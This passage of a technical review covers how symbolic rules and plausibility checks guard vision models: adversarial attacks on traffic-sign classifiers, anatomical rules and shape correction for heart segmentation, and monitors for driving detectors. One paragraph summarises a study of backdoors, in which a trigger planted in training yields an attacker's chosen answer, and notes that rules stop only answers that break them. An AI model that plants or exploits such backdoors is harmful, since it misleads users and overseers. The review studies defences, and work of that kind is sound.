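A test outside machine vision suggests that the additional labels alone can sometimes explain nearly all of CARE's improvement. On malicious PDF files, certified accuracy was 22.6% for a group of ordinary models and 54.5% for CARE, but a single model trained on the additional labels, without rules, reached 53.8%. For animals, the evidence supports the combination of detectors, labels and rules, but does not show how much the rules add. A fair test would keep CARE's larger network and replace its rules with random ones.

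### When a correct rule spreads an error

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) gives an example in which a true rule makes an attack more harmful. Two images show the handwritten digits 1 and 4. The system is given the information that both digits are between 1 and 4 and that they add up to 5. It assigns the first image a probability of 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 2. The second image is so unclear that all four digits get about 0.25, with 4 very slightly ahead.

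Before the attack, the rule helps by leaving only four possible pairs, which raises the probability of the right one, 1 and 4, from 0.226 to about 0.9. If an attack swaps the probabilities for the first image, giving 0.1 for 1 and 0.9 for 2, the system without the rule answers 2 and 4, so one digit is still right. With the rule, the relevant scores are 0.1 × 0.251 = 0.025 for the pair 1 and 4, and 0.9 × 0.2497 = 0.225 for the pair 2 and 3. The system answers 2 and 3 with 90% confidence, and both digits are wrong.

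The same rule can also undo the attack if the evidence from the second image is strong enough. The attack makes the first image favour 2 over 1 by 9 to 1, so the right pair wins if the second image favours 4 over 3 by more than that. If the second image gives 0.95 for 4 and 0.02 for 3, the right pair scores 0.095 and the wrong one 0.018, and the system recovers the first digit with 84% confidence. If the second image favours 4 by less than 9 to 1, the wrong pair wins and the rule spreads the error to the second digit.

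Making the rule soft would not help in the unclear case. For the second image, 4 leads 3 by only half a percent, so even a very small weight on the rule would change the digit. A plausibility check would do less harm, because it could flag that 2 and 4 do not add up to 5 and leave both readings unchanged.

KEMLP avoids the problem in two ways. It uses the octagon detectors' answers unchanged, so a wrong answer from the sign classifier cannot alter the reported shape, whereas CARE revises all the statements together, as the rising probability of "furry" illustrated. KEMLP also gives the main model's answer a fixed weight, however confident the model is. CARE weights each answer by ln(z / (1 − z)), where z is its confidence, so raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.999 increases its weight from 2.2 to 6.9.

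In practice, the revisions helped on balance. At a radius of 0.5, CARE certified 55.6% of the letters, compared with 30.0% for the best method without rules. The rules may still have turned some of the detectors' correct readings of letters into wrong ones. Teso's example matters most for systems with few detectors, where one confident mistake can outweigh everything else.

### Attacks that satisfy the rules

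A "speed limit 20" sign and a "speed limit 120" sign have the same border, so none of KEMLP's border rules can detect a confusion between them. Only the digit detector can, and if an attack fools both it and the main model, nothing is left to correct the error. Misreading 20 as 120 could be as dangerous as missing a stop sign.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) found a similar weakness with *backdoors*, in which an attacker manipulates a model during training so that a hidden trigger later produces a chosen answer. Across four reasoning tasks, the rules could block the attacker's chosen answer if it broke them, but not if it satisfied them. The network learned the trigger in both cases. The protection therefore depends on how many wrong answers the rules exclude. Designers can work this out before an attack by listing the wrong answers that would pass.

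*Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes searching for such failures directly. The method would look for altered images that break a rule such as "if it is red, octagonal and carries a stop label, it is a stop sign", then retrain the network on them. The paper only plans an evaluation, and it notes that retraining could make the network worse at recognising the properties in the rule.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) introduces LAMDA, which puts knowledge about signs into a classifier's weights. It trains the classifier to match its internal description of each image to written descriptions of the signs. LAMDA needs no altered images during training and no additional detectors afterwards. Of the ten methods compared, only LAMDA improved resistance to every attack tested, with every network and data set. It also raised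 accuracy on ordinary images in seven of eight settings, whereas KEMLP had lowered it for the standard model. But LAMDA has no separate octagon detector to check the classifier's output against, so it cannot flag a stop sign that it has misread.

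## Anatomical constraints on heart segmentation

Hearts differ in shape from one patient to the next, unlike stop signs, which all have the same outline. A useful rule about heart shape has to allow for these differences and still exclude shapes that no heart could have.

The task is segmentation, as in the street scenes that Adilova and colleagues studied. A *short-axis* MRI slice cuts across the heart, and a network labels each pixel as the cavity of the left or right ventricle, the *myocardium* (the muscular wall around the left ventricle) or background. Normally the muscle forms a closed ring around the left cavity, and the right cavity lies against the outside of the ring. Doctors use the outlines to calculate measures such as the *ejection fraction*, the share of its blood that a ventricle pumps out with each beat.

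A network can score very well on heart segmentation and still produce an anatomically impossible outline. Suppose the muscle covers 2,000 pixels and the network finds all but 20, which form a narrow cut through the wall. The Dice score is 2 × 1,980 / (1,980 + 2,000), or 0.995, even though the outline leaves the ventricle open to the chest. *An artificial intelligence tool for automated analysis* warns that a network may also label part of the stomach as heart, because the stomach can look like a muscular wall with fluid inside.

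In *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2020) presented a method that tests finished outlines against explicit rules and replaces those that fail. It works with the output of any segmentation method.

### Rules for a possible heart

For short-axis MRI there are 16 rules:

- No holes in either cavity or in the muscle, and no gaps between the muscle and either cavity (5 rules).
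- Only one left cavity, one right cavity and one piece of muscle (3 rules).
- The right cavity touches the muscle, and the left cavity touches neither the right cavity nor the background (3 rules).
- No sharp dents in any of the three parts, and limits on how far the left cavity and the muscle may depart from a circle (5 rules).

Ultrasound images show the heart lengthwise, so they have their own set of 12 constraints. These also cover the left atrium, and one rules out segmentations in which the wall is too thin for the width of the ventricle.

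Each rule is an ordinary image-processing test with a yes-or-no answer. The rules do not need soft truth values because they are not used in the loss function.

### A learned space of valid shapes

The rules can reject an outline but don't supply a better one. To produce one, Painchaud and colleagues used a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses an outline into 32 numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the outline from them. They trained the VAE only on outlines drawn by medical experts, so most of the outlines it can produce look like a heart.

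An ordinary autoencoder assigns each outline a single point in the 32-dimensional space and may leave meaningless regions between these points. A VAE assigns each outline a small cloud of points, and the loss keeps these clouds close to a standard normal distribution, so neighbouring points usually decode to similar shapes. Painchaud and colleagues also trained the VAE so that a single linear neuron could predict a slice's position along the heart from the outline's coordinates, which arranges the shapes in a more orderly way.

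To test the result, they took pairs of real MRI outlines and decoded points on the straight line between their encodings. Of the resulting shapes, 64.8% broke an anatomical rule with an ordinary autoencoder, 5.8% with a plain VAE, and 1.25% with the linear neuron and aligned images.

They then drew random points from the space, decoded them and kept those that passed every rule, until they had 4 million valid shapes. The correction of an invalid outline works as follows:

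1. The encoder converts the outline into a point z.
2. The method finds the nearest of the stored valid points, z′.
3. It searches the line z + α(z′ − z) for the smallest α between 0 and 1 at which the decoded shape passes every rule.

The search halves the interval five times. For example, if shapes on the line become valid at α = 0.3, the search tests 0.5 (valid), 0.25 (invalid), 0.375 (valid), 0.3125 (valid) and 0.28125 (invalid), and uses 0.3125. A valid answer always exists, because α = 1 gives the stored shape.

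### What the correction changed

Painchaud and colleagues corrected the output of 11 methods on ACDC, an MRI data set with 100 training and 50 test patients, and of seven methods on CAMUS, an ultrasound data set of 500 patients. The table shows some of the results. The *Hausdorff distance* is the largest distance from a point on either outline to the nearest point on the other, so it measures the worst boundary error.

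| Method | Impossible outlines | After correction | Dice | Hausdorff distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isensee (MRI) | 128 of 1,076 | 0 | 0.926 → 0.923 | 9.1 → 9.2 |
| Khened (MRI) | 55 of 1,076 | 0 | 0.915 → 0.912 | 11.3 → 10.9 |
| Wolterink (MRI) | 324 of 1,076 | 0 | 0.907 → 0.903 | 10.8 → 11.0 |
| ACNN (MRI) | 139 of 1,076 | 0 | 0.892 → 0.889 | 12.3 → 13.1 |
| Yang (MRI) | 572 of 1,076 | 0 | 0.800 → 0.752 | 27.5 → 10.2 |
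| U-Net (ultrasound) | 84 of 2,000 | 0 | 0.921 → 0.923 | 6.0 → 5.7 |
| SRF (ultrasound) | 101 of 2,000 | 2 | 0.879 → 0.879 | 13.1 → 13.0 |

Dice scores were a poor guide to anatomical plausibility. Wolterink's network scored only 0.008 below Khened's but produced six times as many anatomically impossible segmentations. ACNN used a soft shape prior during training, but 13% of its segmentations still broke an anatomical rule.

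The correction removed every violation on MRI and all but two on ultrasound. It did not make the MRI outlines more accurate. Dice fell for all 11 methods, by 0.005 or less for ten of them, and the Hausdorff distance rose for seven. Since valid outlines pass through unchanged, the whole loss comes from the corrected ones. The solver that enforced the ROAD-R rules similarly achieved full compliance with almost no change in accuracy.

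In Painchaud and colleagues' own results, the method raised the average error of Yang's network in the left ventricle's ejection fraction from 6.2 to 9.1 percentage points. This contradicts their claim that the method does not worsen the overall scores even of inaccurate networks. The network's boundary error did improve greatly, presumably because the correction removed stray pieces far from the heart.

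The size of the shape library also matters. When the researchers replaced each invalid outline with the nearest expert-drawn shape, without the extra samples, Wolterink's Dice score fell from 0.907 to 0.752. In a library of only a hundred patients, the nearest valid shape can differ considerably from the outline it replaces.

### A valid heart, but not this patient's

The autoencoder receives only the outline, not the scan, so it cannot check whether a correction matches the patient's heart. Painchaud and colleagues acknowledge this and show three failures in which the corrected shape was no closer to the truth than the original. In one, the corrected heart lay on its side, which also made the thickness test give a wrong result and caused one of the two remaining violations.

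They argue that doctors cannot trust measurements from an absurd outline, even when they happen to be right. That is reasonable, but doctors should also know which outlines were corrected, as with the corrected traffic lights on ROAD-R.

Later work on ultrasound directly tests how far validity and accuracy can diverge. In *Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Spatio-Temporal Echocardiography Segmentation*, Judge, Duchateau and colleagues (2025) used ten similar rules during training instead of afterwards. They collected pairs of valid and invalid outlines, partly by correcting invalid ones with a variational autoencoder (VAE), and kept only corrections that stayed close to the original. They used these pairs to train a second network to mark errors, given both the outline and the image. They then trained the segmentation network on about 31,000 unlabelled videos, rewarding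 outlines with few marked errors.

The researchers tested it on 128 videos that an expert had annotated. They counted a video as valid only if every frame was, and also measured whether the outline put the two attachment points of the mitral valve within 7.5 mm of the right place:

| Method | Dice | Valid videos | Frames per heartbeat with a misplaced valve point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMUS | 91.0% | 0% | 5.5 |
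| 3D U-Net | 92.2% | 27.3% | 5.4 |
| nnU-Net | 93.8% | 48.4% | 0.6 |
| Rewards for anatomy only | 93.5% | 98.4% | 4.6 |
| Rewards for anatomy and valve position | 94.2% | 96.9% | 1.1 |
| All rewards, with extra tuning on faulty videos | 94.2% | 99.2% | 1.0 |

With rewards for anatomy alone, the system drew a valid heart in nearly every video, compared with half for nnU-Net, but it misplaced the valve points about eight times as often as nnU-Net did. Adding a reward for the valve's position corrected most of the valve errors and slightly lowered validity. The final system still placed the valve less reliably than nnU-Net. Its 99.2% validity is also partly due to training on the same rules used in the test.

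### How often current models draw impossible hearts

SAMUS, a 2024 model trained on large ultrasound collections, produced no valid videos despite a Dice score of 91%. nnU-Net, still a standard baseline, failed on more than half of the videos, although its Dice score was not significantly below the best.

These figures understate how well the networks do on single images. If errors were independent between frames, a network that outlined 98.2% of frames correctly would outline every frame of a 40-frame video correctly only 48% of the time. *Domain Adaptation of Echocardiography Segmentation Via Reinforcement Learning* (Judge, Judge and colleagues, 2024) tested single frames from 220 patients and found that 95.0% of nnU-Net's outlines were valid, compared with 98.9% for an earlier version of the paper's method. In both studies, nnU-Net was trained on one hospital data set and tested on images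 from many other clinics, which makes errors more likely.

A video can also be impossible when every frame is valid, for example if the ventricle suddenly swells for a single frame. Painchaud, Duchateau and colleagues (2021), in *Echocardiography Segmentation with Enforced Temporal Consistency*, detect this by comparing each measurement s, such as the ventricle's area, with its neighbours in time:

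|s(t + 1) + s(t − 1) − 2s(t)| > threshold

An area that rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and then falls to 0.52 gives a value of 0.38, while a steady rise gives 0. In the 2025 study, 46.9% of nnU-Net's videos passed a test of this kind, compared with 93.0% of the full system's.

The problem also occurs outside ultrasound. *A Two Stage Pipeline for Left Atrial Wall Constrained Scar Segmentation* (2026) deals with scar tissue, which can lie only in the wall of the atrium, and reports that nnU-Net had a 22.5% rate of false detections outside that wall.

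Simple anatomical priors may not help much where networks already perform well. Hudler, Thaler and Urschler (2026), in *Evaluation of Anatomical Shape Priors in Deep Learning-Based Cardiac Multi-Compartment Segmentation*, added penalties for unusual volumes, shapes or positions to a 3D U-Net for CT scans. The network's Dice score was 90.85% both without a prior and with the volume penalty, and 90.84% with the shape penalty. A penalty on the distances and angles between the parts lowered it to 88.98%. They conclude that the network had already learned the coarse anatomy from its 20 training scans and that its remaining errors lay along the boundaries. But they measured only overlap and boundary error, which can miss a small hole in the segmentation.

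### Counting pieces and holes

Topology offers a more general way to write many of these rules. The *Betti numbers* of a flat shape count its separate pieces and its holes. Byrne, Clough and colleagues (2021), in *A persistent homology-based topological loss for CNN-based multi-class segmentation of CMR*, describe a short-axis slice as follows:

| Parts | Pieces | Holes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
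| Left cavity | 1 | 0 | It is whole |
| Right cavity | 1 | 0 | It is whole |
| Muscle | 1 | 1 | It forms a ring |
| Muscle and left cavity together | 1 | 0 | The cavity fills the ring |
| Muscle and right cavity together | 1 | 1 | They touch |
| Both cavities together | 2 | 0 | They do not touch |

The number of pieces or holes changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot optimize it directly. Byrne and colleagues instead lower a threshold from 1 to 0 and record how long each piece or hole persists among the pixels whose probability exceeds it. Suppose the muscle forms a ring with probability 0.9, except for a gap at 0.3, and the cavity inside has probability 0.1. The ring closes when the threshold reaches 0.3 and fills in at 0.1, so its hole persists for 0.2. Because the ring should have one hole, the loss adds 1 minus this value, or 0.8. Raising the gap's probability to 0.8 reduces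 this term to 0.3. Any extra piece or hole adds its own persistence to the loss.

*3D Segmentation of Multi-contrast Cardiac Magnetic Resonances With Topological Correction* (Rosales, Doblaré and Pueyo, 2026) applied this loss to three-dimensional scans. The network was retrained briefly on each scan while keeping its output close to its first segmentation. On 21 high-resolution images of pig hearts, the median error in the number of pieces fell from 11 to 1 and the median Dice score rose from 87.0% to 87.4%, but only two of the 21 results had exactly the right topology.

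Scans of living patients were harder to segment, partly because the experts' labels were inconsistent. Heart muscle should contain one tunnel, but the labels most often had seven. Annotators had drawn each slice separately, and breathing and heartbeats had often misaligned the slices. Rosales and colleagues therefore switched off the rules that the typical label violated, except the one that keeps the two cavities separate. Byrne and colleagues found false connections between the left and right heart in another data set's labels.

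This did not prevent a serious failure on scans of patients who had suffered a heart attack. The correction improved the average outline of the damaged muscle, but it made the network miss the damage completely in 10 of 315 scans, compared with none before. The improved boundary error excludes these 10 scans because the Hausdorff distance is undefined when one outline is missing. With nnU-Net as the starting point, the correction caused two such misses. Rosales and colleagues consider it a basic limitation that their rules are the same for every patient, since damaged areas vary in size and distribution. They suggest choosing the rules case by case.

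### Patients who do not fit the rules

Rules based on typical anatomy might reject a diseased heart. To prevent this, Painchaud and colleagues set their thresholds on training data that included both healthy people and patients, so that no clinically relevant outline counted as invalid. This protects patients with an unusually thin wall or a misshapen ventricle if similar cases are in the data. Judge and colleagues report that their system did about as well on patients with an abnormally shaped left ventricle.

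But most of the MRI rules have no threshold to adjust. *Cardiac mechanics modeling* (2025) gives the example of a ventricular septal defect, a hole between the ventricles that turns two cavities into one. A correct outline of this heart breaks the rule that the left cavity must not touch the right one, so the method would replace it with the outline of a heart that has no defect. This error could matter a great deal to a surgeon. *A Topological Loss Function for Deep-Learning Based Image Segmentation Using Persistent Homology* points out that when doctors print a 3D model of such a heart, the segmentation has to get the holes between the chambers right. The topological version is easier to adapt, since somebody who knows about the defect can change the expected number of pieces for the two cavities from 2 to 1.

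*SV-Cine* (Cunge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to people born with only one working ventricle, a condition that affects roughly three to five in 10,000 births. The other ventricle is tiny or absent, and segmentation networks tend to label the large one "left" because it usually is. The system uses the patient's diagnosis as an informed prior, in the form of three yes-or-no facts: whether the left ventricle is underdeveloped, whether the right one is, and whether there is only one ventricle. A small network converts these facts into a scale γ and a shift β for each internal feature h of the segmentation network, which becomes γh + β.

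Only 11 real hearts of this kind were available for development, so the researchers also generated 500 synthetic scans of various heart defects. On 20 patients, the median Dice scores for the right ventricle were:

| Method | Right ventricle |
|---|---|
| CineMA, trained on hearts with two ventricles | 0.00 |
| nnU-Net, trained on the same data as SV-Cine | 0.33 |
| SV-Cine without the diagnosis | 0.14 |
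| SV-Cine | 0.72 |

CineMA had scored 0.911 for the right ventricle on ACDC, so a model that does very well on common heart conditions can fail completely on a rare one. Another network sometimes drew two ventricles in patients with only one, and such an outline could satisfy every rule for a normal heart. The diagnosis clearly helped SV-Cine, but other networks may gain less from it, since nnU-Net scored above 0.14 without it.

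On 19 children from a second hospital, the right-ventricle score held up at 0.73, but the left-ventricle score fell from 0.89 to 0.76. Cunge and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of patients with a dominant right ventricle, who were rare in the training data. They also concede that the system cannot help diagnose new patients, because a cardiologist must first identify the malformation. A wrong diagnosis would probably cause serious segmentation errors, because the system relies heavily on that input.

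## Independent checks on detected objects around a car

Painchaud and colleagues had to judge a heart outline without access to the scan it came from. A car usually has several sensors and sometimes a map, so there is more to check a detected object against. Several research groups have used these to build plausibility checks that run alongside an object detector without changing its weights.

Most of these checks look for *ghosts*, false positives in which the detector reports an object although nothing of the kind is there. Ghosts can cause rear-end collisions if the car brakes for them. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) describes a check for cars detected by MonoRUn, a network that estimates three-dimensional boxes from a camera image. The check compares the detections with lidar measurements and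 a second look at the image.

### Four energies

Each piece of background knowledge becomes an *energy*, a number that is 0 if the detection fits the knowledge perfectly and grows as the fit gets worse:

| Energy | Background knowledge | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A car stands on the ground | (height of the box's underside above the ground)² |
| Rotation | Its wheels touch the ground | (1 − cos θ)² |
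| Shape | Cars have a limited range of shapes | Average of ρ(d²) over the lidar points in the box |
| Silhouette | The shape covers the car's pixels in the image | Average of −ln(pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)) over the pixels |

For the first two, the module estimates the ground as a flat plane. A box 1.5 metres high whose centre is 0.75 metres above the road has a height energy of 0. If the centre is at 1.75 metres, the box floats one metre above the road and the energy is 1. The angle θ measures how far the box leans from the perpendicular to the ground.

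The shape energy uses a model car derived from computer-aided designs in ShapeNet, a public collection. Five numbers vary the model's shape. In the formula, d is the distance from a lidar point to the model's surface, and the function ρ dampens large values so that a few stray points do not dominate. The energy penalises lidar points far from the model, but not parts of the model without lidar points. This makes sense because lidar reaches only the parts of a car that face the sensor, but a flat board might therefore also fit well if its points lie along the model's rear.

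For the silhouette, a separate network, Mask R-CNN, estimates the probability p that a pixel belongs to the car. The module projects the model car into the image and gives each pixel a value π, which is close to 1 if the model car covers the pixel and close to 0 otherwise. A pixel with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if the model car covers it and 2.30 if not.

### Fitting a car before judging the box

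The module first applies tests that take little computation. It considers only detections up to 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and up to 15 metres to either side. It rejects boxes with implausible dimensions, too few lidar points or no matching object in Mask R-CNN's output. It also rejects boxes whose height or rotation energy exceeds 0.5.

For the remaining boxes, it multiplies each energy by a weight, adds the four results and searches for the smallest total. The search can change 12 numbers: three for the position, four for the orientation and five for the shape. It has two steps:

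1. The first step finds the car shape that best matches the lidar points. The shape energy has a weight of 10, height and rotation have 5 each, and the silhouette has 0.5.
2. The second step puts more weight on the ground rules. A real car already stands on the road, so its shape energy hardly changes. If the detector has labelled a truck as a car, the first step may have found a false fit, and enforcing the ground rules should then raise the shape energy.

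The module accepts the detection if the final shape energy is at most 0.5. Vivekanandan and colleagues chose this threshold on artificial data made from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings. They shifted boxes at random and lifted some off the ground, so that half of the boxes were right and half were wrong. The paper lists five weights for the four energies, so anyone reproducing the second step will have to guess its settings.

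The ground tests allow large errors if the limit of 0.5 applies to each energy separately and without weights. A box could then float 0.7 metres above the road and still pass, or lean by almost 73 degrees, because (1 − cos 73°)² is about 0.5. The search may also move the box before the module tests it, so a badly placed box around a real car could pass.

### Fewer ghosts, but no count

Vivekanandan and colleagues tested the check on the easy category of KITTI's road scenes. They report that it achieved much higher average precision than MonoRUn, whether or not MonoRUn was trained with lidar. However, they show this result only as curves and do not state how many false positives the check removed.

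They also report fewer missed cars. Deleting detections cannot reduce the number of missed cars, so something else must explain the improvement. The search may have moved some boxes into a better position, or the distance limit may have excluded the hardest cars from the comparison.

The check rejected some real cars. The paper shows two examples and attributes them to motion artefacts and noise in the lidar data, but it does not count these losses either. This is the most important missing number, because deleting a real car could be much worse than keeping a ghost.

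Speed is another obstacle. The check took an average of 680 milliseconds per object on an ordinary processor. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres. Fitting the shape took most of the time, and the researchers expect a graphics processor to shorten it considerably.

### Looking for arms and wheels

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) presents a check that needs no additional sensor. It cuts the detected region out of the camera image and passes it to a small network, which estimates whether the region contains each of ten parts. Five belong to people (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five to cars (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate). A second small network derives the class from these ten scores alone. If the detector reported a person but the second network derives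 a different class, the check raises an alarm.

The parts play a similar role to the octagon detectors for stop signs, but the second network learns the connection from labelled examples rather than from a written rule such as "a person has a head". An engineer can still read the ten scores to find out why an alarm occurred.

To make the check less sensitive to weather, a filter first turns the image into an edge map that depends little on colour and lighting. In artificial fog, the network with this filter classified 84.7% of people correctly, compared with 34.6% without it. On clear images, the filter lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

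Keser and colleagues then measured how well the check found a detector's false positives, including boxes that overlapped too little with the real object:

| Detections | Extra training on the detector's errors | Errors that raised an alarm | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COCO | No | 4% | 31% |
| Cars, COCO | No | 12% | 44% |
| Pedestrians, KITTI | No | 1% | 83% |
| Cars, KITTI | No | 7% | 96% |
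| Pedestrians, KITTI | Yes | 95% | 72% |
| Cars, KITTI | Yes | 56% | 81% |

Without extra training, the check missed nearly all errors. However, when the researchers inspected more than 50 supposed ghosts in COCO that had raised no alarm, they found that most were due to missing, inaccurate or inconsistent ground-truth labels. Badly placed boxes are a harder problem because a region that contains half a person may be a mistake, or the other half may be behind a parked car.

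The extra training greatly improved the results but departed from part of the original idea. The researchers had argued for a check that works with any detector, because a check built for one detector has to be adapted every time that detector is updated. The version that caught 95% of the pedestrian errors was trained on the mistakes of a single detector, using the same data set used to train that detector.

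### Checking a drone's detections against a map

A map is a more independent reference because it does not come from the camera. Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose using one to check what a drone detects on the ground (*A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*).

Buildings and streets appear on the map, so the check can compare them with the drone's labelled image pixel by pixel. Satellite positioning can be off by up to five metres, so the check first slides the image across the map to find the best match. A pixel scores 0 if image and map disagree and up to 1 if they agree. Matching pixels score lower near the edges of objects, where segmentation networks make more mistakes.

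People and vehicles do not appear on the map, so the check uses the mapped features around them. An ontology lists how likely each type of object is to appear with each feature. In the paper's example, the likelihood of a person is 80% on a pavement and 10% on top of a building. The plausibility of a detection is the average of the likelihoods for everything nearby, excluding zeros.

Because the formula leaves out zeros, an object can be rated more plausible when a combination is impossible than when it is only unlikely. Suppose a detected object has a likelihood of 0.8 with one nearby feature and 0.01 with another. Its plausibility is the average, about 0.41. If the second combination is impossible, its likelihood is 0, the formula ignores it, and the plausibility rises to 0.8.

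The design has no test results. Schmidt and colleagues set the likelihoods for people and vehicles by hand, call them somewhat arbitrary, and leave a numerical evaluation and possible flight tests to future work. They also assume that authorities will be able to certify the map data. They cite a certified terrain model from Lufthansa Systems and Intermap as a precedent, but the check does not use terrain heights, and their illustration uses OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit.

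Even a certified map can be out of date. The paper mentions that a drone must detect changes during flight, such as rivers that have shifted course after heavy rain and buildings under reconstruction. The check would give correct detections of these changes a low plausibility, much as iNaturalist's range maps flag animals that have moved into a new area.

### Predicting the radar echo

Physics can also supply the background knowledge. In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026) check the *heading* of a detected vehicle, the direction it points. An error of a few degrees matters just before a crash, when the car has to predict where the other vehicle will go.

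Their method rotates the detected box in one-degree steps from −10 to +10 degrees. At each angle, a physical model predicts the radar echo, taking into account which sides of the vehicle face the sensor and how strongly its wheels and body reflect. The method compares the position, number and strength of the predicted reflections with those in the real echo, then chooses the heading with the best overall match.

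On 1,192 test frames, the share with a heading error of at least five degrees fell from 23.7% to 15.9%, and the average error fell from 3.50 to 2.84 degrees. These are net changes, and the method can also make a good heading worse. Given the true heading on a different set of frames, it still turned the box by 3.35 degrees on average.

The method cannot detect ghosts because it rescales the mismatch within each frame, so one heading always comes out best, even if no vehicle is there. The evidence is also narrow, since all recordings show a single test car in an indoor hall, with a stationary radar. The detector and the check use the same radar data, and the researchers tuned the physical model on the frames used to train the detector.

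### How many alarms would be false

Whether a check is useful depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose that a check rejects 95% of ghosts and 5% of real objects. For 1,000 detections, the results would be:

| Ghosts among 1,000 detections | Ghosts rejected | Real objects rejected | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
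| 1 | 0.95 | 50 | 98% |

The first row resembles the balanced data on which Vivekanandan and colleagues chose their threshold. But if a better detector produces only ten ghosts in 1,000 detections, and the car deletes everything the same check rejects, it loses about five real objects for every ghost it removes.

Waiting for several alarms in a row would help most if the errors were independent. The chance of three consecutive false alarms for the same real object would then be 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, while the check would still reject 86% of ghosts three times in a row. But a car half hidden behind a van usually stays hidden for more than one frame, so false alarms would tend to repeat and the benefit would be smaller. The car could also keep the rejected object and slow down gently until other evidence shows whether it is real. But too many such interventions would make the car useless.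 *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) makes this a criterion for a good monitor, which should increase safety without making the system less available.

### Objects that the detector missed

None of these box-based checks can find a pedestrian the detector has missed. Keser (2023) explains in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* that a check triggered by a detection can find only false positives. The map comparison, however, can find missed buildings and streets, because the map lists what should be there.

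Other monitors try to predict misses from the detector's internal activity. They learn from its past failures and contain no explicit rules about the world. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built one for a lidar detector and tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes. In 918 of them, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car. The published rates imply the following numbers of alarms:

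| Share of the 918 frames that raise an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 73% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 78% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 82% |

Random alarms would be false 85% of the time, so the monitor is only slightly better than chance by this measure. The test recordings cover about 50 minutes, so at the highest setting the monitor would wrongly flag about 77 frames a minute. Its alarms also don't show where in the scene the problem is. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

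In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) report stronger results for people in ordinary photographs. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision model trained without labels, and rejects the image if the two do not match. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images.

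This does not mean that the detector found more people, because anyone in a rejected image drops out of the calculation. It still missed about one person in six in the images that the monitor accepted. On photographs with rain, snow or fog, it found 71.4% of the people in accepted images, only slightly more than the 68.3% with a simple comparison to the training images. A false-alarm rate of 5% would also be high in a car, since at ten frames a second it could mean up to 30 false alarms a minute.

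### When two readings disagree

A high shape energy means that the camera's box and the lidar points do not fit together, but it does not show which is wrong. Vivekanandan and colleagues always reject the box, so they lost real cars when the lidar data was noisy.

More observers can help settle such conflicts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful and Efficient Semantic Communication*, simulated a server that receives descriptions of the same scene from several vision-language models. The server checks the descriptions against an ontology that forbids combinations such as a door that is both open and closed. Because these rules do not show which statement is false, the server also compares the descriptions. If they name different objects in the same place, it uses the answer from the model that agrees most often with the others. In one example, this corrected "bus" to "truck".

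The comparison flagged 37.5% of the wrongly named objects with two models and 81.3% with seven. A different name from just one model is enough to flag an object, but the paper does not report how many correctly named objects the comparison flagged. If each of the other models independently misnamed 10% of objects, the comparison would flag 10% of the correctly named objects with two models and 47% with seven.

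Feng and colleagues point out that a misclassified object with plausible properties breaks none of their rules. Similarly, the body-part check by Keser and colleagues would probably accept a cyclist whom the detector has labelled as a pedestrian, because both have a head, arms and legs, although cyclists move much faster.

Errors that the detector and the check share are harder to notice. Suppose one detection in 100 is a ghost. If the check fails independently of the detector and accepts 5% of ghosts, one detection in 2,000 is an accepted ghost. If whatever fooled the detector also fools the check half the time, the figure is one in 200. A picture of a car on a billboard could fool the body-part check in this way, because it shows wheels, windows and a licence plate. It could also mislead both MonoRUn and Mask R-CNN, which would leave lidar as the only independent evidence.

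### Tests in a moving car

There is very little evidence of how such checks perform when a vehicle acts on their alarms. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, come closest to providing it. They equipped a Volkswagen ID.3 with one detector for camera images and another for lidar, and compared the detectors' results only within a zone around the car that depends on its speed and steering angle. This avoids alarms about distant objects that pose no immediate danger.

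In a car park test, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the vehicle's path. The camera detector reported a truck, while the lidar detector registered a few points but no vehicle. When the poster entered the zone, this disagreement triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because the box was a real obstacle, even though there was no truck. The design calls for a majority vote among several detectors, but the test had only two, which cannot form a majority when they disagree, so it could not show whether a vote would pick the right one.

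A second monitor checked for scenes unlike the training data. It stopped the car for a person lying on the ground, and the researchers retrained the system on the recording of that scene. On the next run, the system recognised the person and the monitor no longer triggered an emergency stop. The person was still lying in the car's path, but the paper does not describe what the car did instead.

Aslam and colleagues describe these two scenarios as a qualitative first evaluation. They report no rates of false or missed alarms, have not yet validated the planned switch to a simpler backup system, and leave driving on public roads to the next phase. The other measured results come from recordings, in which a false alarm has no consequences because no car brakes in response.

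## The 2018 Uber crash and the assumption about crossings

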